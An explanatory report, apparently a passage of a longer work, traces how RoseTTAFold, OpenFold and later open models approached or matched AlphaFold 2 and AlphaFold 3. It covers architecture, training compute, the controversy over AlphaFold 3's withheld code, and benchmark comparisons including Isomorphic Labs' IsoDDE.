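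Between the complete versions, designs 9 and 12, adding the third track raised contact accuracy by two points and Cα-lDDT from 0.70 to 0.77. It therefore helped more with the finished shape than with predicting which parts touch. Some of the improvement may be due to size, since the final three-track network has 130 million weights and a two-track network shown elsewhere in the supplement has 76 million.

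### How RoseTTAFold works

The final network passes its data through eight blocks with two tracks and then five with three. In each block, it first updates the sequence track. Because related proteins have nearly the same shape, amino acids that touch in one of them usually touch in all. The network therefore pools its attention over the whole alignment:

attention = softmax(Σ Wₙ Qₙ Kₙᵀ).

Qₙ and Kₙ are tables of numbers that the network computes from the nth sequence. Their product gives a score for how relevant each position is to every other. Wₙ reduces the influence of sequences that align poorly at a position. The sum runs over all sequences, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. Baek and colleagues adapted this step from MSA Transformer, a network another team posted in February 2021, more than two months after the talk.

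Next the network looks for positions that change together. Suppose positions 10 and 50 each have a positive charge in half of the related proteins and a negative charge in the other half. If the two positions vary independently, each of the four combinations will appear in about a quarter of the sequences. If they touch, nearly all the sequences will probably have opposite charges at the two positions, because opposite charges attract. To detect such patterns, the network multiplies its numbers for the two positions within each sequence and averages the products over all the sequences, a method taken from CopulaNet. It then merges the result into the pair track, refines the pairs with attention, and uses them to update the sequences again.

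In the last five blocks, the SE(3)-Transformer moves the amino acids in a rough three-dimensional structure. The network uses the new positions to update the sequence track again, now attending only to amino acids within 8, 12, 16 or 20 ångströms of each other.

The laboratory also reused its own work. It trained RoseTTAFold on an extended version of trRosetta's data, with 208,659 protein chains. RoseTTAFold uses the same kind of attention as the laboratory's CASP14 server to merge templates, and DeepAccNet again helps choose the best models.

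### Working around the hardware

The pair track has an entry for every pair of amino acids, so its size grows with the square of the protein's length. A protein of 260 amino acids needs 67,600 entries, and one of 1,000 needs a million. The researchers did not have enough GPU memory to train on large proteins, so they cut any protein longer than 260 amino acids down to that size. They often took two separate segments of the chain, so that the network could still learn how distant parts fit together.

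To predict a whole protein, RoseTTAFold runs on many pairs of segments, each 150 amino acids long, and averages the results, giving more weight to those with higher predicted accuracy. A chain of 600 amino acids, cut into four such segments, would need at least six runs to cover every pair. This workaround unexpectedly gave better structures than predicting the whole protein at once. Baek and colleagues think this is because the network can process only 1,000 sequences at a time, and for each pair the program can select the 1,000 that cover it best.

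RoseTTAFold had also learned to handle gaps in a protein chain, so the researchers could give it two different proteins as if they were one protein with a gap. Although it had trained only on single chains, it predicted quite accurately how the two proteins fit together in about a third of the 68 bacterial pairs tested. AlphaFold 2 had entered CASP14 as a system for single chains.

RoseTTAFold can turn the averaged predictions into a structure in two ways. One version passes the distances and angles to PyRosetta, as trRosetta did. It takes about five minutes on a gaming GPU plus an hour on 15 CPU cores, and it places every atom, including those in the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another. The end-to-end version produces coordinates directly from a final set of equivariant layers. It takes about ten minutes on the same GPU for proteins with fewer than 400 amino acids, but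 longer proteins require a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. It predicts only the backbone.

The version with PyRosetta was more accurate, so the best form of RoseTTAFold finished its structures with trRosetta's old method. The laboratory came close to AlphaFold 2 without getting DeepMind's fifth idea to work fully. Baek and colleagues attribute the weaker end-to-end results to the missing side chains and to limited memory, which kept them from training that version fully. They also suspect that the final equivariant layers add less in RoseTTAFold because the third track already contains similar layers.

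Training took about four weeks on eight V100 GPUs, the model that Facebook and KataGo had used for Go:

8 GPUs × 28 days = 224 GPU-days ≈ 0.6 GPU-years.

This is less than half of what KataGo's 2019 run used. DeepMind had said that training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. If that means three weeks, the total is 2,100 to 4,200 GPU-days, or roughly 10 to 20 times as much as RoseTTAFold used. The ratio is rough because DeepMind didn't say which GPUs it meant, and neither figure includes the computing used on designs that the teams tried and rejected. Microsoft helped pay for the project and donated computing time. But many university laboratories can afford eight GPUs, so the cost of the final run did not keep others from doing the same.

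### How close it came

Baek and colleagues ran RoseTTAFold on the CASP14 targets and compared average TM-scores, which measure the overall similarity between two structures from 0 to 1. Both versions of RoseTTAFold scored higher than trRosetta, the laboratory's human-assisted entry, the server of Yang Zhang's group and the two-track network, but AlphaFold 2 scored higher than all of them. The paper's abstract describes RoseTTAFold's accuracy as "approaching" DeepMind's. Like AlphaFold 2's, its accuracy depended less on the number of related sequences than trRosetta's did.

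This comparison was not blind, because the targets' structures were already known. RoseTTAFold's training data ended in February 2020, before the contest, so the network could not have memorised the targets. But its makers knew which proteins had caused trouble, and this could have influenced their choice between designs. On the other hand, RoseTTAFold ran automatically, while DeepMind's team had intervened by hand on a few targets. For a coronavirus protein called ORF8, for example, DeepMind added five sequences to the MSA and tried more versions of its network until one gave a high-confidence prediction.

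CAMEO runs continuous blind tests of prediction servers by sending them the sequences of proteins whose structures are about to become public. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold did better than every other server on the 69 targets that CAMEO rated medium or hard. The other servers included Robetta, the laboratory's existing public server, and SWISS-MODEL, which builds models from known structures of related proteins. AlphaFold 2 was not among them, so the results confirm the progress since trRosetta but don't show how much of the gap to DeepMind remained.

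The CAMEO dates show that a version of RoseTTAFold was running on 15 May, five and a half months after Jumper's talk. If that version was the final network, which took four weeks to train, the laboratory must have settled on the design by mid-April.

Baek and colleagues also used RoseTTAFold to solve four crystal structures that earlier attempts had failed to solve. X-ray crystallography measures how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but it loses their phases (how the waves line up), which researchers need to calculate where the atoms are. In *molecular replacement*, they use a computer to place an approximate model of the protein in the crystal, then use the phases the model would produce as a starting point. This works only if the model is quite accurate. In all four cases, it worked with RoseTTAFold's models but not with known structures of related proteins or models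 from trRosetta.

For one of them, an enzyme from cattle, the researchers measured how much the better model helped. The software scores each placement of a model. A placement that scores above 60 is almost always right, and one that scores below 30 is probably random. The best available structure of a related protein scored only 11 even when the researchers put it in the correct position, while a search with it produced a wrong placement that scored 22. Models from RoseTTAFold scored between 88 and 148, and between 117 and 188 when the researchers gave less weight to the parts that RoseTTAFold predicted would be inaccurate.

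The other cases took more work. RoseTTAFold's standard models of a fungal protein failed, as had four years of earlier attempts. The researchers then made more varied models from eight different MSAs, removed the parts with a large predicted error, and found a clear solution. For a bacterial surface protein, they had to split the model into two parts. For the last protein, a bacterial enzyme, the search placed five of six copies correctly, and the researchers used a correctly placed pair to find the rest.

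These four proteins were selected, so they don't give a success rate. But nobody knew their structures beforehand, and AlphaFold 2 had passed the same kind of test when its models helped Lupas's group solve a membrane protein. RoseTTAFold could already do some of what had made AlphaFold 2 so impressive for crystallographers who had data but no structure. The laboratory released RoseTTAFold's code and weights and offered it on a public server, though the weights were free only for non-commercial use.

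### Why a gap remained

Baek and colleagues offer three possible reasons why AlphaFold 2 was still better. Their hardware limited the size of their network. DeepMind may have had a better architecture or a better way of measuring errors in training. DeepMind also used far more computation for each prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold made a single pass that took minutes.

The laboratory tested the last explanation by running its own network many times on each protein, feeding predicted structures back in as templates and drawing different random samples of sequences from the MSA. Some of the resulting models were much better than the one from a single pass, but the laboratory couldn't reliably identify them with DeepAccNet. More computing would therefore have helped only if the laboratory also had a better way to recognise a good model. DeepMind's slides list AlphaFold 2's ability to rank models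 by their predicted accuracy among the things that went well.

The team had also started working on the 1,000-sequence limit, since many proteins have more than 10,000 known relatives. It tried a design based on Perceiver, a network DeepMind researchers had published in March 2021. The design keeps a small set of sequences in memory and repeatedly draws information from the rest. The first results were promising, but the new network needed more training before the team could compare it properly with the old one.

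## What did the full AlphaFold 2 paper add, and when was its accuracy matched?

DeepMind's full paper on AlphaFold 2, published on 15 July 2021, confirmed the outline of the network that outsiders had guessed from the CASP14 talk. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*, a review from May 2021, had described two tracks that update each other and a module that turns their output into a structure, and the published network has both.

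Two readers who knew the field well disagreed about how much the paper added. Carlos Outeiral, then a doctoral student, wrote in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) that the lack of surprises was disappointing, since the ideas were exactly those DeepMind had disclosed in the talk. Outeiral attributed the result to superb engineering and plentiful computing. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper before publication, came away more impressed than before, and wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that DeepMind's paper had enough new ideas for six or seven good papers. A team that wants to rebuild the system needs both the main ideas, which Outeiral was judging, and the mechanisms that make them work, which impressed AlQuraishi.

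### What the paper revealed

After the talk, AlQuraishi could not tell how many times AlphaFold 2 updates its sequence and pair tracks. It updates them 192 times. The network has 48 blocks, each of which updates both tracks, and it predicts a structure after the last block. It then feeds its results back into the first block and repeats the process three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call *recycling*. To see how the predicted structure changes, they trained extra modules that produce one after every block. AlphaFold 2 found the shape of the transport protein LmrP within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the coronavirus protein ORF8 almost to the end.

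*Triangle updates* help keep the pair track consistent. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. Earlier networks often predicted distances that contradicted each other, and a separate program had to find a compromise. AlphaFold 2 updates its entry for A–C using the entries for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. This makes it easy for the three entries to influence each other but doesn't enforce the geometric rule, whereas AlQuraishi's own group had been trying to enforce it.

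AlQuraishi had also wondered how the network gets its first coordinates. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, facing the same way, and then moves and turns them over eight rounds. In each round, a mechanism called *invariant point attention* (IPA) decides how much each amino acid influences every other. Leaving out constant factors, the score for the influence of amino acid j on amino acid i is

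score = q_i · k_j + b_ij − γ Σ ‖x_p − y_p‖².

The first term is ordinary attention, which compares a list of numbers representing what is relevant to i (q_i) with a list that describes j (k_j). The second term, b_ij, comes from the pair track. For the third term, the network places several points in space relative to the position and orientation of i (x_p) and a matching set relative to j (y_p). The further apart the matching points are, the lower the score, and γ sets how much this matters. Turning the whole protein moves all the points together, so the distances between them and the score stay the same.

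DeepMind also introduced a new way to measure errors in training, the *frame-aligned point error* (FAPE). It lines up the predicted and measured structures at a single amino acid, matching both its position and its orientation, and measures how far every atom is from its correct place. It then repeats this for every other amino acid:

FAPE = average over all k and i of min(‖x_i − x̂_i‖, d), as seen from amino acid k.

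Here x_i is the predicted position of atom i, x̂_i is its measured position, and d caps each error so that very large ones don't dominate. Suppose the network puts an amino acid in the right place but turns it by 90 degrees. Seen from that amino acid, an atom 10 ångströms away can appear about 14 ångströms (10 × √2) from where it should be. The loss therefore penalises wrong orientations heavily. It also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a loss based only on distances cannot do.

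Finally, DeepMind used the network to produce more training data, a technique called *self-distillation*. It trained a first version on measured structures, predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained the same design from scratch, with 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. DeepMind gave the new network only part of each alignment, so it could not easily reproduce the first network's predictions.

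### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part contributed, DeepMind trained versions of the network with one or more parts missing. It also varied how it ran the finished network. The table combines results reported by Jumper and colleagues with AlQuraishi's reading of their charts.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No self-distillation | Considerably lower |
| Only one of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
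| No IPA, with recycling | Almost unchanged |
| Neither IPA nor recycling | Considerably lower |
| No training on filling in hidden parts of the alignment | Much lower for proteins with few known relatives |
| No averaging over repeated runs | Equal or very close, and eight times faster |
| No final clean-up by a physics program | Unchanged, but with small violations of chemistry |
| One of two databases of environmental DNA removed | 0.4 or 0.7 GDT points lower |
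| Both of these databases removed | 6.1 GDT points lower |

AlQuraishi was shocked by how little removing invariant point attention (IPA) reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Outsiders had expected explicit reasoning in three dimensions to be one of the system's main strengths. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi listed equivariance, the property that IPA provides, among four features central to its success. Without IPA, the network can still predict the coordinates directly from the row of its sequence track that represents the target protein, a method AlQuraishi had thought too crude to work.

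IPA did help, because accuracy fell considerably when DeepMind removed both IPA and recycling. AlQuraishi argued in a post that IPA is very efficient, since its eight rounds could almost make up for losing recycling's three extra passes through 48 much larger blocks. A reader replied that the same chart shows a large drop without recycling, even when IPA remains. The paper supports the reader, since it says that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy.

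The talk had also led people to guess wrongly how AlphaFold 2's three-dimensional part worked. DeepMind had given it almost the same name as a published network, the SE(3)-Transformer, so AlQuraishi and others assumed the two were similar. Baker's laboratory built RoseTTAFold around the published network, and Outeiral reports that most other groups had been experimenting with it too. The method AlphaFold 2 actually used, IPA, turned out to be much simpler. The talk had thus led other teams to a more complicated tool for a part that AlphaFold 2 could almost do without, although the third, three-dimensional track did improve RoseTTAFold.

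AlQuraishi had also guessed wrong about computing power. After the talk, AlQuraishi was puzzled that AlphaFold 2 needed so many GPUs to predict a single structure, and expected to find that DeepMind had solved some problems by using more hardware. Instead, the paper described many ways of reducing computation. DeepMind trained the network mostly on pieces of 256 amino acids but ran it on whole proteins. Computation grows roughly with the cube of the length, so a protein ten times as long as a training piece takes about 1,000 times as much. At CASP14, DeepMind also averaged over repeated runs, which it later found to be almost pointless. Without the averaging, one GPU takes about a minute to predict a protein of 384 amino acids.

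### Did RoseTTAFold prompt the release?

Baker's laboratory posted its RoseTTAFold preprint and code a month before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind seems to have planned its release by then. Outeiral, like some others, first suggested that Baker's laboratory had forced the release, but corrected *AlphaFold 2 is here* after a "reputable source" confirmed that DeepMind had already promised open code in the manuscript it submitted on 11 May. AlQuraishi, who reviewed that manuscript, also wrote that DeepMind had planned the release well before the preprint. These accounts may not be independent, since Outeiral doesn't name the source and few outsiders had read the manuscript.

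Jumper and colleagues give the submission date on the first page of their paper. RoseTTAFold's public test on CAMEO began four days after that date, and its preprint followed in mid-June. If the submitted manuscript already contained the promise, neither the test nor the preprint can have caused it.

Competition may still have affected the timing. *Nature* accepted the paper on 12 July and published it unedited three days later, on the same day that *Science* published RoseTTAFold. DeepMind may also have expected rivals when it promised to release the code. But there is no direct evidence for either, and an academic preprint almost certainly did not force DeepMind to open its code.

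### How OpenFold retrained the network

DeepMind still withheld the training code and the prepared training data, which made it hard to check how it had trained the network. In the original version of his post, for example, AlQuraishi praised a method of stitching together separate pieces of a protein during training. He had read about it in the manuscript he reviewed, but DeepMind had removed it from the final version because the CASP14 system did not use it. A commenter pointed out that, without the training code, nobody could check whether the released networks contained other undocumented changes.

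Several teams wrote the missing code themselves. Arne Elofsson, a protein researcher at Stockholm University, describes two of these systems, OpenFold and Uni-Fold, as clones of AlphaFold that came out about a year after the original (*Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15*, 2022). The Chinese company Baidu released a third, HelixFold, in the summer of 2022.

OpenFold came from AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University and a large group of collaborators. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenFold* that they copied the design so exactly that DeepMind's weights run in their program and their weights run in DeepMind's. Before training their own weights, they could therefore load DeepMind's and check whether their program produced the same structures, a test that no Go team had.

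The main training run used 44 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs and took about 50,000 GPU-hours:

50,000 / 24 ≈ 2,080 GPU-days ≈ 5.7 GPU-years.

At that rate, the run would take about 47 days. DeepMind had trained its network on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days.

OpenFold and AlphaFold 2 were almost equally accurate. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper on OpenFold's training data, compares them on 90 protein domains (units that fold separately) from CASP15, the 2022 round. OpenFold had an average GDT_TS of 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 had 74.6, a difference far smaller than the statistical uncertainty. OpenFold did at least as well on half of the domains. These scores can't be compared with AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 at CASP14, because the proteins were different and the test used only one of AlphaFold 2's five sets of weights.

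However, OpenFold was not completely independent of DeepMind's results, because it was trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. To reproduce self-distillation in full, the team would have had to train one network and use its predicted structures to train a second. This would have taken too much compute, so they predicted about 270,000 structures with DeepMind's weights instead.

Even with the full paper, training sometimes failed. In some runs, accuracy stayed very low for a long time before it suddenly jumped. The cause was the cap on large errors in FAPE. DeepMind's procedure applied the cap to every protein in 90% of batches and to none in the rest. Early in training nearly all errors are large, so a capped batch gave the network almost nothing to learn from. Ahdritz and colleagues applied the cap to about 90% of the proteins within each batch. Of five runs with the old procedure,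 two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did. All 15 runs with the new procedure learned quickly. The team could not tell whether the problem came from DeepMind's method or from a mistake in their own code.

### What OpenFold's training runs showed

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of its training time, and 95% after 2,500 GPU-hours. With 44 GPUs, 1,500 GPU-hours takes about a day and a half, so a team could quickly test changes to the design.

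Baek and colleagues had suggested that RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 because their hardware was limited and because DeepMind had a better architecture. The OpenFold results suggest that the architecture and training method mattered more than the amount of computing in the final training run. Baker's laboratory used about 5,400 GPU-hours for that run (8 GPUs for 28 days), though on an older and slower model of GPU with less memory. With DeepMind's design, that much computing would probably have been enough to come very close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

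The network also needed surprisingly little data. Ahdritz and colleagues trained it on random samples of the full set of roughly 132,000 protein chains and scored the results by Cα-lDDT, the measure from 0 to 1 that Baker's laboratory had used. With 10,000 chains, it had passed 0.81 by 7,000 training steps, while with the full set it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With only 1,000 chains, it still scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold had a median of 0.62 at CASP13 after training on more than 100,000 chains, although the test proteins were different. The alignments themselves contain a lot of structural information, so the result may not carry over to problems that lack such evolutionary data.

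In another test, the team removed whole types of structure from the training data. Many proteins contain both helices (coils) and sheets (strands that lie side by side). A network trained almost entirely on proteins made of one or the other still scored about 0.7 on ordinary proteins. It therefore seems to learn from small local patterns rather than memorise complete shapes.

The second phase of DeepMind's training used longer pieces of 384 amino acids. Ahdritz and colleagues found that this phase improved overall accuracy only modestly, even for proteins of more than 500 amino acids, and mainly removed violations of chemistry. DeepMind had introduced the longer pieces to fix a problem with a very long protein. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that during the contest, parts of a viral protein with 2,180 amino acids came out collapsed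 or unfolded. The team first predicted the parts separately and gave them to the network as templates. Later they found that training on longer pieces solved the problem, and the average GDT_TS over the protein's nine parts rose from 76.7 to 86.5. A team that tested only proteins of ordinary length could easily have missed this benefit.

### When did a different design catch up?

It is harder to say when a network that wasn't a copy of AlphaFold 2 first matched its accuracy. CASP15 doesn't show this, because by then most groups used AlphaFold 2. According to Elofsson, DeepMind's standard program outperformed more than half of the groups. The groups that beat it mostly gave it better alignments or templates, or ran it many times with variations and chose the best result.

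The strongest candidate for matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy is RoseTTAFold2, again from Baker's laboratory. In December 2022, Elofsson wrote that later versions of RoseTTAFold "seem to rival" AlphaFold in accuracy, but gave no scores. RoseTTAFold2 followed in 2023. It kept the three tracks but adopted recycling and FAPE, and it trained partly on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. Its developers reported that it was as accurate as AlphaFold 2 on single proteins, without IPA or DeepMind's triangle attention. This fits the ablation results, in which AlphaFold 2 still worked well without IPA and with only one kind of triangle update. But *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review from January 2024, still recommended AlphaFold 2 for predicting individual structures.

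The lag therefore depends on what other teams started from and what counts as a match:

| Starting point | Replication | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, 1 December 2020 | RoseTTAFold comes close, mid-June 2021 | 6½ months |
| Full paper, running code and weights, 15 July 2021 | Retrained copies match AlphaFold 2, around mid-2022 | About 1 year |
| Full paper, running code and weights, 15 July 2021 | A different design matches it, late 2022 or 2023 | About 1½ to 2 years |

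Teams took longer to match AlphaFold 2 with the full paper than to come close with only the outline. This doesn't mean the paper was less useful, because the last part of the gap was probably the hardest to close, and teams had less reason to hurry after July 2021. Before then, a biologist who wanted predictions close to AlphaFold 2's had to wait for someone to build a rival. Afterwards, anyone with a suitable GPU could run the original, and teams rebuilt it mainly to study or change it.

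## What happened when AlphaFold 3 was published without its code?

DeepMind withheld both the running code and the weights when it published AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, on 8 May 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, described the system in detail and included pseudocode, but outsiders could use it only through a website. Anyone who wanted a copy had to build one from the paper, as the Go teams had done. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind that had helped develop AlphaFold 3, announced a stronger system but revealed almost nothing about how it works.

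### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Most proteins function by binding to other molecules. Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein's surface, and an antibody recognises a virus by binding to one of its proteins. DeepMind first built AlphaFold 2 for single protein chains. AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of several molecules, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and *ligands* (small molecules that bind to a protein). Abramson and colleagues report that it did substantially better than strong specialised programs in all but one category.

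Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, summarise how AlphaFold 3 and its imitators work in two steps:

H = Trunk(input), structure ~ Diffusion(· | H).

The trunk is a large network based on AlphaFold 2's. It turns the sequences and alignments into a table, H, with an entry for every pair of units, such as amino acids or ligand atoms. A smaller network, the diffusion module, uses H to place all the atoms. The sign ~ means that the module draws the structure at random from those it predicts to be likely.

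To train a diffusion module, developers take a measured structure X₀ and add noise:

X = X₀ + σε.

Here ε is a random shift for every atom and σ sets how large the shifts are. The network learns to recover X₀ from X using H. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. AlphaFold 2 moved each amino acid as a rigid piece, which doesn't suit drug molecules because they contain no amino acids. A network that places individual atoms can handle both proteins and drug molecules.

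Each prediction starts from different noise, so the program gives a different structure every time. Users generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score from the program. This can fail because the program never produces a good structure, or because it produces one but gives a worse one a higher score.

### The protest over the missing code

The website limited how many predictions users could make each day and prohibited them from using it for drug development. According to Fraser Lab, a structural biology group, it also accepted only 20 natural metabolites and ions. Researchers therefore could not test AlphaFold 3 on drug molecules they chose, although its predictions for such molecules were among its main advances. The lab complained that it could not even reproduce the paper's figures.

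GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that structural biologists were emailing each other in protest within an hour of AlphaFold 3's publication. On 14 May a group of them sent *Nature* a letter arguing that DeepMind had disclosed enough for an announcement on a company website, but not for a scientific paper. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that he had asked for the code repeatedly during the review and never received it.

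*Nature* defended itself in an editorial. Judging by Fraser Lab's reply, the editorial argued partly that companies might stop publishing their research if journals held them to the usual rules. Fraser Lab rejected this and accused the journal of bending its standards to suit corporate interests. The editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also appeared to cite biosecurity, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind said that the website balanced researchers' access against protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

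DeepMind soon gave way and promised to release the code within half a year, which it did on 11 November 2024, six months after the paper. Goddard (2024) noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that nobody could use the code commercially, and that anyone who wanted the weights had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could apply. A year later DeepMind still had not released the training code, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025).

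Because of these terms, other teams had a stronger reason to rebuild AlphaFold 3 than AlphaFold 2, which companies could use freely from January 2022. A drug company that wanted to run AlphaFold 3 on its own computers had to wait for someone to build an equivalent.

### Four rebuilds in eight months

| System | Developer | Preprint | Time since the AlphaFold 3 paper | Was DeepMind's code out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
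| HelixFold3 | Baidu | End of August 2024 | Under 4 months | No |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | October 2024 | About 5 months | No |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | About 6 months | For about a week |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | January 2025 | About 8 months | For about two months |

Baidu and Chai Discovery certainly worked without DeepMind's code. MIT almost certainly did too, since training such a network takes much longer than a week. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* announced the most open release of the four at the time, with the training code, weights and training data all licensed for commercial use. MIT described Boltz-1 as the first fully commercially available open-source model to match AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

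The rebuilt systems follow the published design closely. A programmer has converted the weights of seven of these models to run in one modified copy of DeepMind's code, as *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* explains. Jang and colleagues find that the models differ mainly in their training, including the data and settings. Competent teams could evidently reconstruct the architecture from the AlphaFold 3 paper within months.

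Matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy took longer. In *FoldBench*, Xu and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 1,500 test structures in nine categories and found that all such programs do worse on ligands unlike those in their training data, and that antibodies remain especially difficult. In 2025 a newer model, IntFold, matched AlphaFold 3 on this benchmark, predicting 72.9% of protein pairs correctly. According to Tamarind Bio's *A New Best Structure Prediction Protocol*, IntFold clearly beat all four earlier rebuilds and MIT's next version, Boltz-2. MIT's claim for Boltz-1 therefore did not hold up on FoldBench. Tamarind sells access to these programs, so it has an interest in promoting new ones. But in *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*, Baker's laboratory also described a gap between AlphaFold 3 and the open versions, and said its own rebuild, RosettaFold-3, narrowed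 it.

AlQuraishi's consortium, which had replicated AlphaFold 2 in about a year, took almost 18 months to release a preview of OpenFold3. The preview launched on 28 October 2025 (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*), and its documentation still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as a goal (OpenFold). It roughly matched AlphaFold 3 on fairly familiar ligands but trailed on the most unfamiliar ones and did much worse on antibodies, according to Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*. For the first six months, the team had no DeepMind weights to check its program against, unlike with AlphaFold 2. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the training data as well and reported that an updated version was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule.

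Meanwhile, some teams built models that did things AlphaFold 3 could not. In 2025, MIT and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, which predicts *binding affinity*, or how strongly a molecule holds on to a protein, as well as structure (MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model*). Drug developers need the affinity as much as the structure.

### Do open models now equal AlphaFold 3?

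The most useful comparison is the one Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published in September 2026, because they ran AlphaFold 3 and three open models themselves. Each model produced 25 structures per target, and the one with the model's highest confidence score was used. For complexes of two proteins, a prediction counts as correct if it scores at least 0.23 on DockQ, which rates how well the two surfaces meet from 0 to 1. For ligands, the main condition is that the predicted position is within 2 ångströms of the measured one.

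| FoldBench category | AlphaFold 3 | Protenix-v1 | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two proteins (274 targets) | 74.1% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| Protein and ligand (526) | 61.2% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 55.3% |
| Antibody and its target (170) | 52.4% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 59.4% |

ESMFold2 comes from the research organisation Biohub and OpenDDE from the company Aureka. Both appeared in mid-2026, about two years after the AlphaFold 3 paper, under licences that allow commercial use. ESMFold2 did at least as well as AlphaFold 3 in all three categories. The antibody results are the least certain. With 170 targets, each score has a standard error of nearly four points from chance alone, and OpenDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 is 12 antibodies.

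Other tests show much larger leads. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports antibody scores for ESMFold2 and OpenDDE that are 17 to 19 points higher than KAIST's, on nearly the same set of targets:

| Who ran the antibody test | AlphaFold 3 | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenDDE's developers | 48.8% | 58.1% | 70.0% |
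| Tamarind Bio | 47.9% (published earlier) | 71.1% | 76.1% |

Tamarind ran the new models itself but took AlphaFold 3's score from earlier work, so its comparison mixes differences between the models with differences in how people ran them, such as the alignments supplied or the number of structures generated. Tamarind's margins shrank on a second, stricter antibody test. AlphaFold 3 scored 60.9%, compared with 64.5% for OpenDDE, 68.2% for a version of OpenDDE specialised for antibodies, 65.5% for ESMFold2 and 58.2% for ByteDance's Protenix-v2. The open models have probably caught up with AlphaFold 3 on common tasks, but their lead on antibodies depends heavily on the test.

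Other models may not match AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar ligands. The Runs N' Poses benchmark groups its targets by their similarity to structures from before the usual training cutoff. On 90 ligands from the least similar group, Jang and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 28.9%, ESMFold2 on 27.8% and Protenix-v1 on 21.1%.

### What Isomorphic Labs disclosed

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, with results far above these. The table shows the main figures from its technical report, as reported in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

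| Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Least familiar ligands, Runs N' Poses | 50% | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Ligands, FoldBench | 76.0% | 64.9% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Antibodies, FoldBench | 75.6% | 47.9% (AlphaFold 3) |
| High-quality predictions (DockQ above 0.8) for 334 new antibody complexes | 39% | 17% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Binding affinity, FEP+ 4 (correlation with measurements) | 0.85 | 0.78 (physics simulation) |
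| Binding affinity, OpenFE (correlation with measurements) | 0.73 | 0.72 (physics simulation) |

The result in the first row impressed specialists most. A program can do well on a ligand by memorizing a similar one from its training data, but drug developers often work with molecules unlike any in the public data. AlQuraishi told *Nature* that handling such molecules was the really hard problem and that Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel" to make progress on it. He called IsoDDE an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4 (Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*). The affinity results are more mixed. Isomorphic says IsoDDE can surpass physics simulations, which need a measured crystal structure to start from, but the methods are nearly equal on one of the two benchmarks above.

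IsoDDE can also look for pockets where a drug might bind, using only the protein's sequence. Isomorphic tried it on cereblon, a protein that drug developers had targeted through essentially one pocket for 15 years. Experimenters had recently found a second pocket, which stays closed until a molecule binds there. IsoDDE located both pockets, though both were already known when Isomorphic ran the test.

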